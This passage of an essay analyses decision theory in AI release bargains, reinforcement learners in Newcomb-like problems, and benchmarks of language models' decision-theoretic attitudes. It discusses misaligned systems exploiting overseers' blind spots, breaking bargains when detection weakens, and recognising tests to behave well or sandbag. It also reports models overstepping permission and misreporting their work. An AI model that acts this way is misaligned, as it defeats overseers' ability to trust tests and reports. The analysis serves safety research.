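Soares makes nearly this claim. He takes a single star system to be about 10⁻²⁴ of what the AI system could reach, and thinks a superintelligence could push *r* below that by examining records of what the overseers looked at and finding that they had looked in the wrong place. He compares the evidence required to about 75 coin tosses (10²⁴ is closer to 80). An FDT agent can use this evidence without losing anything, because overseers who looked in the wrong place didn't respond to its policy. But the claim that the records would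 provide such strong evidence is a guess about abilities that nobody can yet test. The reader also warned that a system willing to spare some resources for people might still kill hundreds of millions of them in a conflict.

The calculation also assumes that twice the resources are worth twice as much to the system. If their value instead grows with the square root of the amount, keeping half is worth about 71% as much as keeping everything, and *a* needs to exceed *b* by only about 41%. Soares accepts that small concessions are easier to obtain than large ones, though he still expects the system to make none.

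Wei Dai objected that Yudkowsky had been more hopeful some 15 years earlier, when he argued in a discussion that smart players should cooperate even with players who could not fully predict them. Dai thought that if this applied to people, they could build a misaligned superintelligence and expect it to treat them well. Yudkowsky answered that he had not had humans in mind when he wrote about less capable players. Another participant replied that people currently have no way to make their choice of which system to build depend on how it would treat them. This is Soares's point about *a* and *b*, and it seems to be the right answer to the argument as Dai presents it.

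A more speculative objection is to the premise that the system cares only about its own gains. An updateless agent judges its policy by the probabilities it had before certain observations, and it is unclear how far back the agent should go. One reader suggested that it might go back to a point before it knew which agent it was. It would then have reason to give weight to the overseers' interests, since it might have turned out to be one of them. The reader said this idea might be crazy, and FDT does not require it.

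Soares thinks the bargain is pointless, because overseers who could verify that a system would share half could use the same understanding to build one that helps people without getting anything in return. This is plausible, but checking a machine and designing one are different skills. A mechanic may be able to tell that a car's brakes work without being able to design a car. Soares allows for this gap, saying only that the two abilities probably go together.

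### Cooperation without FDT

Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AI systems, argues that agents can make bargains like this one without any special decision theory. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A CDT agent who can only choose between these two acts will defect.

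Programs that can read each other's code have more options. One program, which DiGiovanni credits to McAfee, cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If one CDT agent expects the other to submit this program, it does best to submit the same one, because the other program will read it and cooperate, which is an entirely causal influence. Later versions use proofs or simulations, so the programs do not have to be identical.

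CDT is the same in both cases, but in the second the agent can also make a conditional commitment, and CDT recommends making it. By the same reasoning, a confined CDT system could make a commitment to share, in a form its overseers can read, and they would release it because of that commitment.

FDT's supporters reply that their agent needs no such preparation and can cooperate on the spot. DiGiovanni answers with a dilemma. If an agent commits to FDT in advance, it has prepared after all, as a CDT agent could have done. If it adopts FDT only when it faces the choice, its supporters must explain why the other party's decision should depend on this new way of reasoning. If overseers modelled a system as a CDT agent and did not foresee its conversion to FDT, the conversion was not a reason for releasing it. If they did foresee the conversion, their forecast may depend on it, but they must have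 understood the system very well.

DiGiovanni's argument counts against the claim that FDT agents must do better than CDT agents. It doesn't make release safer, because overseers still have to check that the commitment is real and that the system can't remove it later. He stresses elsewhere that commitments to behave in unusual ways can be hard to make credible.

He also distinguishes cooperating from bargaining. Conditional commitments work well when both sides want the same outcome and only need assurance that the other will do its part. They are less useful when each side prefers a different deal. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, the system gains from the bargain as long as it gives up less than 90%. The overseers want it to give up nearly that much, while the system wants to give up almost nothing. Each has a reason to commit to its own demand before hearing the other's, and if the demands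 are incompatible there may be no deal. Soares's example avoids this problem by fixing the share at half.

### Unable to do harm, or able and refraining

Overseers may also make forecasts when no bargain is involved. Suppose they correctly predict that neither of two systems will break into a company's servers this month. One system lacks the skill and would fail even if it tried, like Ruth in her locked office. The other has the skill but reliably doesn't use it, as Clara reliably stays on the ward.

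The two systems may have identical records but can behave differently when something changes. It also matters why the capable system refrains. It may be keeping its side of a bargain, or it may not want to do harm.

| What changes | System that lacks the skill | System that refrains to keep a bargain | System that does not want to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in becomes more profitable | Still fails | May break in | Refrains unless it wants the gain more |
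| It gets better tools or training | May become able to break in | Was able already | Refrains unless training changes what it wants |
| The overseers' forecasts become less accurate | Still fails | May break in | Still refrains |

A small change in the overseers' demands or in their ability to detect traitors can lead a system to break the bargain, even if it has acquired no new ability or goal. With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.4, an FDT agent gives up half of what it gains, because keeping the bargain is worth 0.45 and breaking it is worth 0.4. If the overseers ask for 60%, keeping the bargain is worth only 0.36, so the agent breaks it. The agent also breaks it if they ask for half but get worse at detecting traitors, so that *b* rises to 0.5.

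A run of correct forecasts gives overseers good evidence about what the system will do in similar conditions. It does not show whether the system could have done otherwise, why it refrained, or whether the overseers' decision to release it depended on its choice. To find out whether it can break into servers, they need to see what happens when it has a reason to. They could give it permission to attack a dummy server. Getting in would show that it has the ability. Inability is harder to establish, because the system might fail on purpose.

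OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows that these questions are separate. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that testers gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when tested without the safeguards of its public version, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. A lack of ability can't explain GPT-6 Astra's result. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity because, with suitable tools, it could find new weaknesses in secure systems and exploit them without human help.

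The 0% therefore measures restraint, which can vary with the situation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra *more* likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The two findings are compatible because the tests were different, but they make it hard to predict from either result how the model would behave in a third situation.

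A perfect score also leaves room for rare failures. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a model that has behaved well in 300 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. Over a million similar tasks, that would mean about 10,000 failures.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

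Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, while the Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of later models instead.

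In one way this fits the model of release well. OpenAI's staff used tests to forecast how the system would behave with users, and acted on the forecast before any user had access to the system. Their decision also depended on the test results. Soares had imagined that overseers would release a system because competitors were close behind, but OpenAI held this one back after it failed the tests, even though the next day was its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products.

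But there was no bargain, and nothing in these reports suggests that the system chose its behaviour with its release in mind. OpenAI withheld the model because of faults that appeared in testing, which is ordinary cause and effect, so the case does not distinguish CDT from FDT. The case would be closer to Soares's example if the model had behaved perfectly in testing and the staff had withheld it because they expected it to behave differently after release.

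Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", in which a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A lazy model may have a good safety record only because it seldom reaches the point at which overstepping its permission would help. Making it more persistent could then reveal that it was already disposed to overstep, though the reports do not establish that this happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

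OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had briefly paused training of its most capable systems after a series of security incidents, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access removes an option during training, whereas the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet mostly concerned how a model uses the options it has.

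OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report, with the release. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much of that fault OpenAI had corrected since GPT-6.1 Astra.

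The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A system that can do this reliably can pass every test and still behave differently in use, so overseers are as likely to release one that would misbehave as one that would not. These signs do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves this way, but they already make some of its results harder to interpret. When outside evaluators assessed its biological skills, one group found large improvements, while two experts found it weak at devising threats. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. If so, the low scores are weak evidence of what it could do if it were inclined to.

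## Learning agents and language models in problems with predictors

Developers do not usually program a decision theory into a system such as GPT-6 Astra. Its way of choosing comes from its training. One can still ask whether the trained system in effect treats its option as the single act it is about to perform or as the policy that produces its acts. The answer matters when somebody is predicting its behaviour.

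In reinforcement learning, a program tries acts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such a program learns when its environment responds to how it tends to behave. In one example, engineers test a self-driving car by choosing at random each day between a careful and an aggressive driving style, and other drivers don't know which. The careful style will probably look better, because having fewer accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But once careful cars are common, people learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut in front of them. Journeys then take longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

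Bell and colleagues call such a problem a Newcomblike decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of acts, a rule for how one state follows another, a rule for rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the act. Here they can also depend directly on the learner's policy, which gives each act a probability in each state.

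### How a learner comes to take both boxes

Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's problem many times. Let *p* be its current probability of taking only box B. The predictor knows *p* but not how the learner's random choice will turn out, so she fills box B with probability *p*. Bell and colleagues use smaller payoffs, but with the usual dollar figures the averages are:

One box: 1,000,000*p*

Both boxes: 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

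The whole policy: 1,000 + 999,000*p*

A common method called Q-learning keeps an estimate *Q* of what each act pays. In a problem with a single state, like this one, the learner corrects its estimate for an act after each round in which it takes that act:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × payoff

Here *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. A "softmax" learner then chooses each act with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *Q*/*τ*. The temperature *τ* starts high, so the learner often tries both acts. As *τ* falls, the learner increasingly favours the act with the higher estimate.

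If the estimates keep up with the current policy, the one for both boxes is always $1,000 higher. That fixes *p* at each temperature:

| Temperature *τ* | Probability of taking one box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 47.5% | $475,546 |
| $1,000 | 26.9% | $269,672 |
| $500 | 11.9% | $120,084 |
| $100 | 0.005% | $1,045 |

As the temperature approaches zero, so does *p*, and the learner ends up with $1,000 a round. It would earn $1,000,000 a round if *p* were 1.

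The learner's estimates are accurate. As *p* falls, box B is empty more often and both estimates fall, but the learner compares them only with each other. It treats the act as its option and its own policy as part of the environment, much as a CDT agent treats the forecast as fixed.

A predictor who foresees the act itself produces the opposite result. If she is right 99% of the time about either choice, the learner will average $990,000 when it takes one box and $11,000 when it takes both, so the same method will teach it to take one. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary learning problem. They consider the version in which the predictor knows only the probabilities more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code can know its probabilities even if the program chooses using pseudorandom numbers. A predictor who can also reproduce those numbers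 could foresee the act itself.

### Where learning can settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a wide class of learners can settle only on a "strongly ratifiable" policy, meaning that every act the policy ever takes has the highest expected payoff, given that the learner is following that policy. If some other act had a higher expected payoff under the policy, a learner that kept trying every act now and then, and whose estimates became accurate, would begin to favour that act and so would not have settled.

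In Newcomb's problem, only the policy of always taking both boxes passes this test. Always taking one box fails, because under that policy taking both boxes would pay $1,001,000.

A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that the acts it still takes pay equally well. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, including always taking one box. Suppose a learner takes both boxes early on and finds box B empty, then takes only box B and finds it full, and never takes both again. It earns $1,000,000 a round because it never corrects its out-of-date estimate of $1,000 for taking both boxes. Exploration can help a proof-based program avoid the five-and-ten problem, but here it would lead the learner away from the better policy.

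Sometimes the best policy does not meet even the weaker condition. Bell and colleagues describe a problem with two acts in which rewards are highest when the learner chooses the acts almost equally often, but the first act's reward is always 1 higher than the second's. The best policy takes the first act 50.5% of the time. No learner of this kind can converge to this policy, because it will learn that the first act has the higher reward and choose it more often.

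A strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever payoffs change continuously with the policy, but a learning agent may not reach it. Suppose Death knows how likely the traveller is to go to each city, but not which she will choose. Her best policy, and the only strongly ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. An "epsilon-greedy" learner takes the act with the higher estimated value except for occasional random trials, so it always strongly favours one city and cannot settle on an even split.

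A softmax learner can do better. In one set of simulations, surviving was worth 10, dying in Damascus 0 and dying in Aleppo 5. If *q* is the probability of going to Aleppo, the payoffs are:

Aleppo: 5*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 5*q*

Damascus: 10*q*

They are equal when *q* is two thirds, which is also the best policy. The softmax learner reliably found it if the temperature fell slowly enough.

Softmax learners fail to settle on a policy in other problems too. Bell and colleagues construct one with three acts in which the only strongly ratifiable policy is an even mixture, but a learner that comes close to it tends to drift away. They prove that such a learner almost certainly never settles. They suspect that this also happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, when the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In their simulations,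 epsilon-greedy learners kept switching between the acts, at longer and longer intervals.

All of these learners assign values to acts. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that instead assign values to whole policies and usually settle on the best policy they consider. Such a learner could play a thousand rounds with *p* at 0 and a thousand with *p* at 1, compare the payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000 per round, and keep the second policy.

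### Changing the act or the rule behind it

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes the same distinction with diagrams. In its graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff. Another node, for the agent's decision rule, has an arrow to the decision and a chain of arrows through the predictor's method to the prediction.

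An EDT agent supposes that she has learned her decision, which is evidence about her rule and so about the prediction. A CDT agent imagines setting her decision from outside. This cuts the arrow from her rule to her decision, so the prediction stays the same. An FDT agent imagines setting her rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

The theories also differ in whether they are updateless, as FDT is, or "updateful", meaning that the agent considers what she has observed. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories. The last column of the table covers a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code.

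| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

FDT needs more than a choice of rules, as updateless CDT shows. An updateless CDT agent chooses her rule by its ordinary physical effects. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor responds to her rule, but she defects against her twin in the prisoner's dilemma because the twin runs a separate physical copy of the rule, which changing her own copy would not affect. An FDT agent instead supposes that the function she and her twin both compute returns a different output, which changes both their choices.

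The graphs also show what evidence each theory needs. An EDT agent can watch similar agents and record how they fare. A CDT agent needs a randomised trial that assigns acts in a way the predictor could not foresee, and an updateless CDT agent needs one that assigns rules. Nobody has yet described an experiment that would provide the evidence an FDT agent needs. This helps explain the result for the learner that ends up with $1,000. Its random choices amount to a trial of acts under a nearly constant rule, and such a trial gives CDT's answer.

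Natural selection, by contrast, acts on whole decision rules. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* simulated this in 2020 with 3,000 agents, half following FDT and half CDT. They faced transparent boxes with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. After each generation, the program copied successful agents more often and removed unsuccessful ones, and FDT agents soon took over the population. When the prizes were random and the predictor's accuracy varied between 50% and 100%, they took over in three of six runs. FDT agents have no advantage when the predictor is too inaccurate for the prizes at stake, because they then take both boxes, as CDT agents do.

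The simulation also included a prisoner's dilemma. Agents scored 7 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and 1 for cooperating with a defector. Each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. In the first generation, the expected score per round was 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for CDT agents, and 3.1 for agents who always cooperated.

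There were no EDT agents, and the FDT agents assumed, correctly, that others of their type would reason as they did. In the game with boxes, a simple agent that always left box A behind when both were full would have done just as well as FDT at 99% accuracy. The result therefore supports a claim Parfit already accepted, that agents do better if they are disposed to leave the money. It does not show that leaving it is rational once the agent can see that both boxes are full.

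### What language models endorse

Language models learn partly by imitating text and partly from rewards, so none of these simple learners describes them fully, but researchers can test them with questions. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2024, and the work has grown into a benchmark called DTBench. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test whether a model can reason correctly about such problems, and random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 test the model's attitude, such as whether it recommends taking one box, and have no objectively correct answer. The division is useful because a model can work out what CDT recommends and still recommend something else.

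More capable models tend to favour EDT. Oesterheld and colleagues first reported this trend, and Anthropic found it again when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. An informal analysis that year put the correlation between the two DTBench scores at 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's and 0.8 across all models, but did not establish the cause. Better reasoning might lead models towards one-boxing, but so might training on text by people who favour it. The correlation alone does not make EDT more likely to be right.

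"Favouring EDT" here mostly means favouring one-boxing, since EDT and FDT give different answers to few of the questions. Emery Cooper, one of the benchmark's authors, informally sorted the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Excluding some that are poor guides to a model's attitude, there were 17, and EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them. In one of the 13, a problem similar to the smoking lesion, the model picked the equivalent of not smoking, although FDT and a refined EDT both recommend smoking. So the model does not seem to apply either theory consistently.

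A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory in all 100 of their answers. In another, a Claude Fable model took both boxes when asked in the usual way, but only box B when told to ignore what most philosophers think. Some answers may therefore reflect expert opinion and be weak evidence of how the model itself would choose.

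### What they do in a game

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Models | Response as the stated similarity rises |
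|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | from always defecting to always cooperating, which they reach between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | always defects |
| GPT-4o | chooses more or less at random throughout |

Kundu and colleagues represent the reasoning of the models that switch by supposing that if one player changes its act, the other makes the same change with probability *b* and otherwise doesn't change. With the payoffs from the evolutionary simulation, two defectors get 4 each. A defector considering cooperation expects 7*b* + 1 × (1 − *b*) = 1 + 6*b*, which is more than 4 when *b* exceeds one half. Defection is best when *b* is 0, as in standard game theory, because the other player never follows. If *b* is 1, the other player always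 follows, as a perfect twin would.

The models' written reasoning fits this picture fairly well. It nearly always refers to the model's own payoff, and at high similarity it often includes the point that similar players will choose alike. GPT-5.4 mini tends to reason, as CDT does, that it cannot influence the other player's choice, and it defects even at 100% similarity.

But some of the cooperation seems to be a response to the mere mention of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when they were told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the same information was presented as a measure of difference. An agent following EDT would want to know what the score measured before relying on it.

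### Training that changes the answer

A model's behaviour and the decision theory it endorses can change together. In an informal experiment in 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 each, and two defectors got 0 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. The model answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by how it would have done against the other 15, and the training reinforced answers that scored above the group's average.

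Suppose eight of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and a defecting answer meets eight cooperators and seven defectors:

Cooperate: (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15 = −0.07

Defect: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 1.07

Defecting answers outscore cooperating ones by the same amount in any mixture, so training always favours defection, even though 16 cooperating answers would score 1 each and 16 defecting answers would score 0. The same thing happens to the learner in Newcomb's problem. The grading compares acts within a group and treats the model's overall tendency to cooperate as part of the environment.

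After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The researchers think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on exact copies of this game. They have no good estimate of how strong the effect would be in more realistic training.

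Attitudes can also shift when the training has nothing to do with predictors. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen and Gemma models to behave like the risk-averse agent in a written description. An agent who fitted the description exactly would value a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. They aimed to make bargains with misaligned systems cheaper, since a sufficiently risk-averse system would prefer a modest sure payment to a gamble on rebellion. Agreement with EDT fell somewhat in all four models, and agreement with CDT rose in three.

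Dhoot and colleagues think a small move towards CDT suits the purpose. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent each face a separate gamble with good odds. If one copy treats her choice as evidence of what the others will choose, she will think that if she accepts, they probably all will, and their combined winnings will then almost certainly be large. An agent who cares about the total may therefore stop being cautious.

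### Forecasting a trained system

Developers have an advantage over most predictors in philosophy because they can run the model itself on the same prompt as often as they like. A thousand independent runs will usually give the probability of an answer to within about three percentage points. The developers can then know the model's policy for that prompt without knowing its next answer, like Bell and colleagues' predictor.

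Forecasting what a language model will do with a different prompt is harder. Dhoot and colleagues compared their character-trained models with others trained directly on a benchmark's multiple-choice format. They then changed the format, for instance by asking the model to divide up a budget. For the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions still made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, while the benchmark-trained versions did so 46% to 57% of the time. With no menu to choose from, the benchmark-trained versions often put the whole budget on the gamble. Their good results in the original format were a poor guide to how cautious they would be in general. All four character-trained models also developed a stronger preference for short-term rewards, which was not a goal of the training.

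Models may also be poor at forecasting one another. When Kundu and colleagues had models read each other's reasoning and judge how similar they were, the models consistently rated each other as highly similar and cooperated more reliably than they did with most similarity scores they were given. Yet when told the similarity is 100%, GPT-5.4 mini always defects and Gemini 3 Flash always cooperates, so Gemini would risk the game's worst payoff if it cooperated with GPT because their reasoning looked alike.

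If a model can tell when it is being tested, testers may see only the part of its policy that applies to tests. Developers now look for this ability. In its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) says it investigated awareness of being evaluated.

Suppose a model oversteps its permission in 10% of real tasks but never in a task it recognises as a test. If it recognises 90% of tests and takes the rest to be real, it will overstep in 1% of tests. If it recognises 99%, it will overstep in 0.1%. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the developers more confident in the wrong figure. They would do better to make the tests harder to tell from real work, or to monitor the model in use.
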